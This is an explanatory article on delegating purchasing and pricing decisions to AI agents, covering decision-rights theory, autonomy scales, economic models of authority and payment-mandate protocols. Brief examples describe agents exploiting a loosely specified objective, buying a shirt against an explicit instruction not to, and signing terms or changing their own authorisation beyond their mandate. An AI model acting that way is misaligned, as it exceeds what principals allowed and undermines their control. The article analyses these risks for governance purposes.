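# Delegating economic decisions to AI agents: decision rights, automated execution and human override

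## What is handed over when a machine makes an economic decision

Delegating an economic decision to an AI agent means letting software choose what to buy, what price to charge, which trade to make or where a budget goes, and letting that choice take effect. An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal on someone's behalf, rather than only giving advice. The person or firm it decides for is the principal, economists' term for anyone who leaves a decision to an employee, broker or manager. Firms have used simple machine rules for reordering and payment for decades. Agents that run on language models can take over much more of the work, and some already do. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) mentions Pactum AI, whose software automates the many smaller supplier negotiations at firms such as Walmart.

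Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy its packaging. When cardboard boxes run low, the agent collects offers from suppliers, picks one, sends a purchase order for €8,000 and pays the invoice. The agent's capability is what it could do with the right access, such as read a quotation, compare delivery dates or fill in an order form. Its permission is what the firm's systems and rules let it do, such as log in to the ordering system or charge a company card. A decision right goes further than either, because it is the recognised right to make a particular choice and have others carry it out. Once the agent has picked supplier B, the warehouse expects B's delivery and the accounts department pays B's invoice without reviewing the choice.

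An agent can have one of these without the others. A very capable agent with no login can only advise. An agent whose login is too broad may have the access to add a new supplier to the firm's books but not the right to do so, because the firm reserves that choice for its head of purchasing. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, similarly distinguishes between an agent's intrinsic capabilities, the actions its deployment makes feasible, and the actions its principal has authorised. Delegation also leaves somebody answerable. If the furniture maker's agent orders €8,000 of boxes in the wrong size, someone at the firm has to explain it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define delegation as more than splitting a task into pieces, because whoever delegates also assigns authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome.

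### The four steps of a decision

Buying the boxes involves several kinds of work, and a firm can hand over some of them and keep the rest. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), a study of why large corporations survive although the managers who run them own little of them, provides the standard breakdown of a decision into four steps. Initiation means proposing what to do, such as buying 5,000 boxes from supplier B at €1.60 each. Ratification means choosing which proposals go ahead. Implementation means carrying out the ratified proposals, here by sending the order and paying. Monitoring means measuring how well the decision-makers did and rewarding them accordingly, for instance by comparing the prices the agent paid with market prices and then raising or cutting its spending limit.

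Each step can go to the machine without the others. If the agent only initiates, it proposes supplier B and a human buyer does everything else. If it only implements, the buyer picks the supplier and the agent does the paperwork. An agent can also ratify, accepting or refusing employees' purchase requests, or monitor, checking invoices that humans have already settled. When most people hear "human in the loop", they picture an agent that initiates and implements while the buyer ratifies.

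Fama and Jensen found that large organisations separate "decision management", which is initiating and implementing decisions, from "decision control", which is ratifying and monitoring them. Managers who do not bear much of the gain or loss from their decisions are more likely to stray from the interests of those who do, so the organisations that survive keep anyone from holding both management and control over the same decision. The exception is the small firm where only one or two people have the relevant knowledge. It is more efficient to let them do everything, and making them owners provides the protection, because they lose their own money when they choose badly.

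An AI agent loses no money when it overpays for boxes. Applied to machines, the theory therefore favours not letting a purchasing agent ratify or monitor its own decisions. The fit is imperfect because Fama and Jensen had self-interested people in mind, whereas Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They see much of the danger in objectives that designers specify badly or that a system satisfies through a loophole. A purchasing agent told to get the lowest unit price might order ten years' supply of boxes for the volume discount. The firm still needs someone to catch that order, even though nobody's self-interest is involved. The reward half of monitoring carries over less well, since the agent has no salary or shares at stake.

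### Who decides, on paper and in fact

Formal authority is the right, assigned by rules or contracts, to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, regardless of who holds the formal right. For example, if a firm's rules require the head of purchasing to sign every order, she has formal authority over the choice of supplier. But if an AI agent has read 200 quotations and she signs whatever it sends her without reading any, the agent has real authority over that choice. Economists model this gap largely in terms of who holds the information. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls the extreme form "quasi-automation", in which a human serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process.

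The reverse can also happen. A firm may give its agent the formal right to place orders on its own, while a buyer quietly rewrites half of them before they go out.

Several other terms describe the points at which a human can step in. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the same €8,000 order under each.

| Term | What happens to the order |
|---|---|
| Automated execution | The agent sends the order, and no human approves that particular order. |
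| Approval | The order waits. It goes out only if the buyer consents. |
| Override | The buyer cancels this order or replaces supplier B with supplier C. The agent's other orders continue. |
| Emergency stop | The firm halts everything the agent is executing, including this order if it has not yet gone out. |
| Reversal after the fact | The order has gone out. The buyer asks supplier B to cancel it, or returns the boxes for a refund. |
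| Exception | Supplier B is new to the firm, and the agent may not settle orders with new suppliers alone. |
| Escalation | The agent passes the exception to the buyer, or to another reviewer, for a decision. |

An emergency stop prevents further orders but does not undo those already placed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that an action's reversibility depends on what the tool does and what a rollback costs, regardless of whether a human or a machine approved it. The paper distinguishes drafts, pending records and editable fields from final submissions and payments, which are costly to undo. Anyone can delete an unsent order for boxes, but reversing a paid one may require the supplier's cooperation, even if a human approved it.

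Approval and escalation also differ in what triggers them. Safin and Balta describe a checkpoint as a pause that occurs at a fixed step every time, however good the agent's work is, so an auditor can see in advance where the reviews will fall. They use escalation for a pause that the agent starts, for example when its confidence drops or the inputs contradict each other. The buyer doesn't have to review routine orders, but the agent must detect which orders are not routine. A rule in the agent's mandate, the recorded instruction and limits within which it may act, can do part of that work. For example, software can check whether a supplier is new without making a judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers most of these arrangements with the term "human oversight", which EDPS (2025) defines as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its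 decisions and can intervene. A buyer who reads the agent's log every Friday but cannot cancel anything would meet only part of that definition.

### From levels of automation to user roles

Engineers were ranking the division of labour between people and computers long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and how an operator's control over them changes with the degree of automation. Their scale of ten levels became the model for many others. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces a version from the American Bureau of Shipping, which runs as follows when the task is buying boxes:

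1. The computer gives no help, and the buyer does everything.
2. It lists all the possible suppliers.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It places the order if the buyer approves.
6. It gives the buyer a limited time to veto, then places the order.
7. It places the order and then informs the buyer.
8. It informs the buyer only if asked.
9. It informs the buyer only if it decides to.
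10. It decides and acts on everything and ignores the buyer.

The rungs measure different things. From 2 to 4 the computer does more of the searching and selecting, from 5 to 7 the buyer has less chance to intervene, and from 8 onwards the buyer loses information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with part of this by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The furniture maker's agent might search and compare without human help, leave the choice of supplier to the buyer, and then order and pay automatically. That arrangement has no obvious rung on a single ladder, but the four-part model can describe its levels of automation as high, high, low and high. The model is more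 detailed than Fama and Jensen's steps at the start, where it divides the groundwork for a proposal into acquisition and analysis, but it has no step for measuring how the purchase turned out.

A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is based on the user's role. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement, and it describes five roles. As an operator, a buyer runs the purchase and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of an offer. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. As a consultant, she gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads, and she may have to ask for changes because she can't edit its work directly. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs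 her approval for something consequential, and she can list in advance which actions require her consent. As an observer, she can read the activity log.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the observer cannot give input or change the agent's course, and can only shut off all its activity. A buyer in this role has an emergency stop but no override, so she can block one bad purchase order only by blocking them all. Safin and Balta adapted the same five roles for regulated settings, but their observer "can intervene", so two firms could each report a level 5 purchasing agent and leave their buyers with quite different powers.

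Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. In their example, the agent's model, tools and working environment stay the same at every level, as does the request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes. A highly capable agent can be required to check in before every step, even if an agent with only a calculator is allowed to run unattended. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since used the five roles to classify by risk the agents that companies build for internal use, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

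### What one scale hides

A level number alone is a poor guide to risk, as an example from Feng and colleagues shows. An agent that earns revenue unaided ranks above one that first needs a user's approval, but the two are about equally risky if the user approves with a click. Scales also differ in what they grade, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts current ones by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

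Donnat's objection is more basic. She argues that any single number omits the information a regulator or a firm most needs, and she replaces it with separate degrees of independence for eight operational functions: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration of other agents, memory and learning. At the low end of execution, an agent drafts an email for a human to send; at the high end, it carries out trades until the task is complete. At the low end of decision-making, an agent refers a trade-off between cost and speed to a human; at the high end, it commits capital without approval. One purchasing agent may devise the firm's whole sourcing strategy but be unable to place an order, while another may place and pay for hundreds of orders a week from a list that a human wrote. The two could have the same average score, but they would go wrong in different ways.

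Donnat puts two more functions above the eight, setting the direction and defining the boundaries, and these normally belong to the principal. So the agent that sends hundreds of orders without approval may still have no say over its goals. The firm decided that it wants low cost and on-time delivery, and it also decided which goods the agent buys and from whom. Trumpler and colleagues make this separation a rule. In their scheme, a human owns the goal at every level of autonomy. As autonomy increases, the agent first takes over executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking goals into parts, and finally interpreting the goals.

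The line between setting goals and carrying them out is probably not so clean. Whoever interprets the instruction "keep packaging costs down" has to decide whether a late delivery counts as a cost, which is a choice about what the firm wants. Donnat allows that an AI system may end up exercising the principal's functions, either by design or because it plans freely under a vague goal, and that an agent that can change its own authorisation has received more than operational freedom. A firm that wants to keep control of its goals therefore has to write them down in some detail.

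There is also a practical reason not to treat more autonomy as better. Trumpler and colleagues scored agents in the beer distribution game, a classic simulation in which each stage of a supply chain orders stock from the next. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomous agents helped stages further up the chain but hurt those nearer the customer. This result may not carry over to real purchasing departments, but it fits the view that autonomy and competence need to be measured separately.

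### Standing orders, pricing algorithms and language-model agents

Automated execution is much older than AI agents. Machines that execute without approval differ in how much they decide. A standing order to buy 1,000 boxes whenever stock falls below 400 leaves the machine no discretion. A person made the whole decision when writing the rule, and the machine carries it out even when the factory is closed. The National Academies describe automated systems in this strict sense as following rigid rules that allow no deviation, and contrast them with autonomous systems, which can work out several courses of action and choose one.

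A trained pricing algorithm has discretion over one variable, the price. It learns from data how to set the price of a chair, for example, based on demand, stock and rivals' prices, and nobody specifies in advance what that price will be on a given day. But it cannot discontinue the chair or renegotiate with the timber merchant. Its owners can narrow its discretion further with a price floor and ceiling, or widen it by letting the algorithm keep learning from live sales.

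A language-model agent chooses the steps as well as the values. An agent told to restock boxes may ask for samples, haggle, split the order between two suppliers or pass part of the search to another agent. Trumpler and colleagues see this as the break with older business automation, where designers set the workflow in advance. How much an agent decides varies widely, since an instruction can prescribe every step or let the agent set its own sub-goals.

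The amount of discretion a system has does not determine how much is at stake in its decisions. A pricing algorithm may reset ten thousand prices overnight with no one monitoring it, while a far more flexible language-model agent may be allowed only to write drafts.

### A recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects

The furniture maker could change its procedure so that the agent sends the buyer a recommendation, such as "5,000 boxes from supplier B", instead of ordering on its own authority. If nobody objects within an hour, the system places the order. The firm might well describe this as an advisory tool with a human in charge.

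The established scales disagree on where to place an arrangement in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. It is step 6 on the ten-step ladder, just past the point where the computer needs consent. A British industry code for unmanned ships, which the National Academies also reproduce, calls it "Delegated". The vessel announces a planned action, and the operator has a set time to veto it before the vessel acts. The certification agency Bureau Veritas uses nearly the same label, "human delegated", for the opposite default, in which the operator must confirm each decision. None of Feng and colleagues' five roles fits the arrangement, because an approver must actively sign off and an observer cannot object to a single action.

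Approval is defined as consent that an order requires before it goes out. This order requires none, so the arrangement is automated execution with a period for override, and the firm's "recommendation" is a decision that takes effect later.

A buyer who reads the message, agrees and does nothing has ratified the order as surely as if she had clicked a button. But the record looks the same if she was asleep, and then the only human choice behind the purchase is that of whoever set up the one-hour rule and so accepted in advance a whole class of orders nobody had seen. She keeps formal authority to block the order throughout the hour, but her real authority depends on how much of that hour she can spend checking it. One message on a Tuesday morning leaves time to ring supplier C, sixty messages leave a minute each, and a message at three on Sunday morning probably leaves no time at all. Once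 the hour is over, she can only try to reverse the order, on whatever terms supplier B offers.

The two arrangements differ in what happens to the order when nobody responds. It goes out if the machine executes on its own, and lapses if a human must approve it. The furniture maker could keep the same agent, message and hour, and switch between the arrangements by changing only that default.

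## When a firm gains by giving the decision to the machine

The furniture maker could let its buyer choose the box supplier with suggestions from an AI. Or it could let the AI choose and turn to the buyer only when the AI has no answer. Which arrangement is better depends both on who chooses better and on how hard the buyer works to find the right answer, since people work less when someone else will probably decide. Economists developed a theory of this problem for bosses and subordinates, and later adapted it to machines.

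### Control against initiative

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a principal and a subordinate who have to pick one of several projects. Suppose the principal is the owner of the furniture firm and the subordinate is the buyer. The projects look alike at the start, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick blindly. The owner's favourite project earns the firm a profit of B. The buyer's favourite gives her a private benefit of b, such as less work or better career prospects. If the buyer's favourite goes ahead, the firm can expect only αB, and if the owner's goes ahead, the buyer can expect only βb. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree.

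The owner and the buyer can each find out what the projects are worth, but only with effort, and they succeed with probabilities E and e respectively. If the owner keeps formal authority, he picks his own favourite when he is informed and otherwise accepts whatever an informed buyer proposes. If he gives formal authority to the buyer, she picks her favourite when she is informed and takes his suggestion only when she isn't.

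The allocation therefore matters only when both are informed. In that case an owner with formal authority overrules the buyer, and her research goes to waste. She expects this, so she does less research. Giving her the right to decide raises her initiative, but the owner loses control over the choice. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should keep the decisions he already knows well, since he gains little from a subordinate's initiative in these, and those where the subordinate already trusts him (β is high). They note that companies often leave purchasing to their divisions but keep advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, because one division's preferred choice in these areas could hurt the rest of the firm.

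An AI searches no less carefully when someone may overrule it. In this theory, the main benefit of delegating to people is that they show more initiative, so delegating to a machine doesn't bring that benefit. But the people who work alongside the machine still respond to who has the final say.

### A buyer and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the owner's research with an AI. E is now the chance that the AI learns what every project is worth, at no extra cost to the firm. When the AI succeeds, it picks or recommends the firm's preferred project. The buyer's effort e is still her chance of learning the payoffs, and it costs her g(e).

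The firm first gives the decision right to the buyer or the AI, and the buyer then chooses how hard to work. Whichever side lacks the right reports what it has found, and the other side chooses. If neither has learned anything, they settle for a neutral project that is worth zero to everyone. The expected payoffs are:

| | Buyer holds the right | AI holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
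| Buyer | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

In the upper left cell, the buyer is informed with probability e, in which case she picks her favourite, which is worth αB to the firm. Otherwise she follows the AI if it has an answer. In the upper right cell, the firm follows the AI if it has an answer and uses the buyer's proposal only if it doesn't.

The buyer works up to the point where a little more effort costs her as much as it brings in. Differentiating her two payoffs with respect to e gives the two effort conditions:

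- (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) when she holds the right
- (1 − E)b = g′(e) when the AI holds it

If she holds the decision right and her work succeeds, she gets b instead of the Eβb she could expect from following the AI. If the AI holds the right, her work matters only when the AI fails, which happens in a share 1 − E of cases. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard with the right as without it. She also works less as the AI improves, whoever holds the right. Athey and colleagues compare this to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel.

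The buyer's effort is e(H) when she decides and e(AI) when the AI does. Subtracting one of the firm's payoffs from the other shows that the firm does at least as well with the AI in charge if α(1 − E)e(AI) is at least (α − E)e(H). This always holds when E is at least α, because the AI's success rate alone then equals or exceeds what the firm would get from a buyer who was always informed.

### A worked example

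Let α be 0.9 and β be 0.5, so the buyer's favourite is worth 90% as much to the firm as its own, and the firm's favourite is worth half as much to her as her own. If B and b are both 1 and the cost of effort is e²/2, then g′(e) is e, so her effort is 1 − 0.5E when she decides and 1 − E when the AI does.

| AI's success rate E | Buyer's effort if she decides | Firm's payoff | Buyer's effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
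|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.900 | | |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.60 | 0.724 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.860 | 0.20 | 0.836 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

At E = 0.8 with the AI in charge, the firm gets its best project 80% of the time. In the remaining 20%, the buyer has an answer only one time in five, so there is no answer in 16% of all cases. If she decides instead, that share falls to 8%, and the firm gains more from this reduction than it loses from her slightly worse choices.

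Either way, the firm would have been better off without this AI. If the buyer decides, the firm's payoff falls until E reaches 0.45 and doesn't return to 0.9 until E is 0.9. Letting the AI decide is better for the firm than letting the buyer decide once E exceeds 0.875, but it is better than having no AI only once E exceeds about 0.889. Between those two values, the firm does best without the AI, but if it uses the AI anyway, it should let the AI decide.

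When the buyer has the right to decide and an AI of E = 0.8, her payoff net of effort is 0.58, compared with 0.50 without the AI. She gains from the AI even though it costs her employer money, so her enthusiasm for it would be weak evidence that the firm benefits.

A mediocre AI is a danger mainly to firms whose people were doing very well without it. The size of the harm here depends on the generous assumption that b = 1, under which a buyer without AI works so hard that she always finds out what the projects are worth. If b is 0.8 instead, she finds out 80% of the time and the firm gets 0.720 without AI. An AI with E = 0.4 then leaves the firm's payoff unchanged, and one with E = 0.8 raises it to 0.848 if she keeps the right to decide.

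The firm also gains sooner by handing over the decision if the buyer's effort depends less on the AI. If the cost of effort is e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), then e(H)/e(AI) equals ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ), which gets closer to 1 as γ rises. (The 2020 working paper prints this ratio inverted, but the version here follows from its effort conditions.) With γ = 3 and the other original values unchanged, an AI of E = 0.8 gives the firm 0.905 when the AI decides and 0.884 when the buyer does.

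### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should make the decision and by whether the firm would want a better system. A *replacement AI* is reliable enough to decide. An *augmentation AI* is less reliable, so the decision stays with the people it works beside, whose interests are close to the firm's and whose effort hardly changes in response to the AI. The firm would want any improvement to either type.

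The other two types are the *unreliable AI* and the *antagonistic AI*. An unreliable AI holds the decision right, but the firm deliberately keeps it less capable than it could be so that people stay alert for the cases it misses. An antagonistic AI only advises, and the firm biases it towards options its employees dislike, so they do more research of their own to avoid those options. In the earlier example of the buyer with b = 0.8 and an AI with E = 0.4, the firm got 0.720. If every suggestion from the AI were worth 0.8 to the firm and nothing to the buyer, she would work as hard as she would without the AI, and the firm would get 0.784.

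Athey and colleagues give no example of a firm that has built either of these. The case for making an AI slightly worse is also fragile, because with the worked example's quadratic effort cost, the firm's payoff is U-shaped in E whenever the buyer decides, so the firm wants either the best AI available or none. There is also a much less perverse way to keep people working.

### Letting the AI go first

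The buyer in the model has to choose her effort before she knows whether the AI has an answer. If the AI instead ran first and sent her only the cases it could not settle, she would know that her work counted, and with the original numbers she would put full effort into each case. The firm would get E + (1 − E) × 0.9, which is 0.94 with the mediocre AI of E = 0.4 and 0.98 with E = 0.8. Under this arrangement, even a very weak AI would not leave the firm worse off. This result depends on the model's assumption that the AI always detects its own failures, whereas a real AI may be confident in a wrong answer.

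Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) arrived at a similar policy using an online fact-checking experiment. They found it best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Both automation and human judgement were valuable, but once the confident cases were automated, showing people the prediction added almost nothing. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which supports the model's central assumption. Unlike the buyer in the model, however, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information.

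People can sensibly choose to put in less effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She accepts if the AI's chance of being right exceeds hers minus an allowance for effort. If she would be right 85% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and the allowance is 10 points, she accepts the AI's answer even though her own would more likely be right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they checked AI output less when they were rushed or when little was at stake. One began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. These are self-reports, but they suggest that effort depends on the task as well as on the AI's average quality. For example, a buyer might skim a €200 order but read a €200,000 contract closely.

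The model also covers only one decision, so it leaves out the skills a buyer may lose over years of relying on the AI.

### When saved effort belongs to the principal

So far the firm has gained nothing from the buyer's lighter workload, because her wage is fixed and only she bore the effort. A consumer or a sole trader does benefit from the effort they save. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, treat demand for AI agents as a trade-off between decision quality and effort. People use an agent to make better decisions than they could alone, or to get decisions of similar or even lower quality with far less work.

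The worked example illustrates the second case if the owner does her own buying. She is then both principal and human agent, so α and β are 1 and she bears the effort cost herself. Without AI she always chooses well, at an effort cost of 0.50, for a net payoff of 0.50. With an AI of E = 0.4 she makes a good choice only 76% of the time, but her effort cost falls to 0.18 and her net payoff rises to 0.58. The same mediocre AI that hurt the firm helps her, although her decisions get worse. A firm can share in this gain if it can move the buyer's freed hours to other work, but the gain won't show up in a comparison of decision quality alone.

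Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. A small order of boxes doesn't justify the time a buyer would need to collect 40 quotations, but an agent can collect them at very low cost. They expect early adoption in markets where people already pay intermediaries, such as property and recruitment.

### An AI with slightly different aims

Athey and colleagues assume in their basic model that an informed AI always picks what is best for the firm. In the original example with E = 0.9, a five per cent mismatch is enough to reverse the recommendation to give the AI authority. AI authority gave the firm 0.909, but this drops to 0.864 if the AI's choices are on average worth only 95% of the firm's best option. The firm gets about 0.880 if the buyer decides with the same AI as her adviser, assuming the AI's choices are worth as much to her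 as before, and still gets 0.900 without any AI.

Shahidi and colleagues describe two causes of such a mismatch. The principal may be unable to put all her preferences into words, and the agent may misunderstand those she does express. They expect both problems to matter more when a decision has many dimensions. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout. By that reasoning, a firm can let an agent reorder standard boxes sooner than it can let one choose a long-term packaging partner.

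Economists know this as the problem of incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every situation, so it matters who decides the cases it leaves out. The right to decide them is called the residual right of control, and in the theory that Aghion and Tirole build on, it belongs to whoever owns the asset in question. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) treats an AI's objective as a contract with gaps. Suppose a supplier offers the furniture maker's agent a 15% discount in return for two years of exclusivity. The agent's mandate covers price and delivery dates but doesn't mention exclusivity. If the agent signs, it has used a residual right that the firm never meant to give it.

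A firm can keep the right to overrule more easily with an AI than with a person, because it can withdraw the AI's access at any time without breaking a promise to it. Full delegation in Aghion and Tirole's sense means that the principal cannot overrule the agent. Most firms would give an AI something closer to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can step in later at a cost. If cancelling a box order costs €500, the buyer will cancel only when a better choice would save more than that, so she will let smaller mistakes stand even if she notices them.

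*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that these theories all assume the organisation sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. A firm that rents its AI from an outside developer controls only some of those boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents act for many users or for other agents, whose objectives the firm may not know.

### Asking for advice instead

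The firm could also keep the decision and ask the AI for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal often does better by handing control to a better-informed agent than by asking for its advice, even if their interests differ, as long as the conflict is small compared with the principal's uncertainty.

Suppose a firm needs somewhere between 0 and 10,000 boxes, with every number equally likely, and its losses grow with the square of the error. A human stock manager knows the right number but always prefers to have 1,000 more. If he decides, the firm ends up with 1,000 too many. If he only advises, he has a reason to exaggerate, and the firm knows it, so a precise figure from him isn't credible. In the most informative equilibrium, he can say only "low", when the need is below 3,000, or "high". The firm then orders the middle of the range,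 1,500 or 6,500 boxes, and its typical error (the root mean square) is about 1,760. That is larger than the error of 1,000 when he decides, so the firm loses more from the missing information than it would from giving up control.

The firm can do better still by limiting what he may choose. If he can order at most 9,000 boxes, the typical error falls to about 930. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a principal who can't give away the final decision but can rule out options in advance. A university does this when it commits to either granting a lecturer tenure or letting her go. Ruling out options gives the agent less reason to distort his advice, and can serve the principal better than full delegation.

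*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested such choices in the laboratory. Participants acting as managers could ask an informed worker for a message, or let the worker choose from a set of projects that the manager could restrict. Their choices did not follow the theory closely. Those who delegated set tighter limits when interests were less aligned, but the choice between delegating and asking showed no significant steady relationship with alignment, and many managers kept the decision. Asking also worked better than the standard predictions suggested, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted.

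Dessein's argument depends on the agent having a motive to distort its advice. An AI with no stake in the size of the order has no reason to exaggerate, so the firm can use its estimate without letting it decide. The remaining reason to let it decide is to save the time a person would take to read the advice and act on it. An AI from a box supplier or a marketplace that earns a commission does have a motive to distort. But the firm may not know how strong the bias is or which way it runs, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that Dessein's result can fail when the size or direction of the conflict depends on what only the agent knows.

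Economists also disagree about whether a firm should keep a veto. Dessein finds that a veto usually hurts the principal unless its interests and the agent's are in extreme conflict. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, presents a model in which that result does not hold. Mylovanov (2004) proves that a veto can achieve any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives if the principal can choose in advance what happens after a veto. For the furniture maker, a veto that triggers a standing order from its usual supplier is more useful than one that leaves the factory without boxes.

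### Authority that follows the record

All these calculations treat the AI's reliability as known, but the firm has to estimate it, and the thresholds in the worked example are close together. Suppose the firm has checked 20 of the agent's purchases and found 18 good ones. Its best estimate of E is 0.9, which favours giving the AI the decision right. But the standard error is about 0.07, so E could easily be 0.8, in which case the buyer should decide. Even with 180 good purchases out of 200, the standard error is about 0.02.

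Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously instead of setting it once. Under this proposal, an organisation always has two recommendations, one from the AI and one from a reference process it has validated independently. It acts on a weighted average of the two, and the AI's authority is the weight given to its recommendation. If the AI suggests ordering 6,000 boxes, the reference process suggests 4,000 and the AI's weight is 0.25, the organisation orders 4,500.

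The firm uses Bayesian updating to estimate the state of its environment. Suppose it believes there is a 30% chance that the cardboard market is heading for a shortage, and the AI's reading of the news puts the chance at 80%. The firm multiplies the two probabilities for each state and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Its new belief in a shortage is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. The AI's track record is a separate input that measures its past reliability. Dixon then computes a risk score that rises when beliefs are spread out, when they shift suddenly and when the possible losses are large. A higher score lowers the AI's weight, but the AI's stated confidence does not change that weight by itself.

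Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulated financial markets. The policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulled decisions back towards the reference process did slightly better. In separate simulations where the AI failed partway through, the policy earned 5.6% a year, while following the AI without restraint lost 2.5%. When the AI was excellent, the policy's caution reduced the return from 8.9% to 6.1%.

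The scores somewhat overstate the policy's advantage, because Dixon graded all six on the objective that his was built to maximise. On return relative to risk, its average rank was no better than that of a simple confidence threshold. Averaging also suits a portfolio or an order quantity better than a choice between two suppliers, where the firm has to pick one or split the order. The method also needs a reference process that works without the AI. If the furniture maker lets its old reordering rule lapse, or moves its buyer to other work, it has nothing to shift authority back to.

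## How an agent's authority to spend is written, limited and disputed

A firm's suppliers and bank can't see how much it has decided to trust its agent. Before a supplier ships €8,000 of boxes, it wants to know that the furniture maker will honour the order, and the bank wants to know that it may release the money. When a person buys something, a signature or a click is usually enough proof of both. An agent that buys while its principal is asleep has to provide some other proof.

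A credential gives the agent access to the money. It is data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or authority, such as a card number or a login token. The mandate limits what the agent may do with that access. The intention is what the principal wanted, and she may never have put much of it into words.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) illustrates the difference with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop fills the order because it receives a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. Only the company that provides the agent has a record of the instruction not to buy. The purchase breaks the mandate even though the credential is valid. If the user had asked the agent to buy a shirt for under $30 and it had chosen a colour he hates, the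 purchase would have satisfied the mandate but not his intention.

Payment companies are trying to tie the credential more closely to the mandate. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, an earlier standard for purchases inside ChatGPT, a payment token works once and only within set allowances. In October 2026 American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework, in which the customer approves a record of her instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget. The agent can then obtain a substitute card number whose scope depends on those instructions, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations at launch.

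### One purchase through Google's protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for writing and checking mandates. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of a $199 pair of gold trainers.

The purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the card and the payee. It goes to the credential provider (the company that holds the user's card details) and to the merchant's payment processor. A mandate is "open" while it contains only limits, and "closed" once it refers to one finished cart.

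If the user is present, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The user asks for the trainers, and the agent fills a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the cart, which fixes the goods and the price.
3. The agent picks one of the user's cards and drafts both mandates for this cart.
4. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's phone wallet, displays the drafts. The user confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates with her key.
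5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with the cart and requests payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this cart and processes the payment.
8. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

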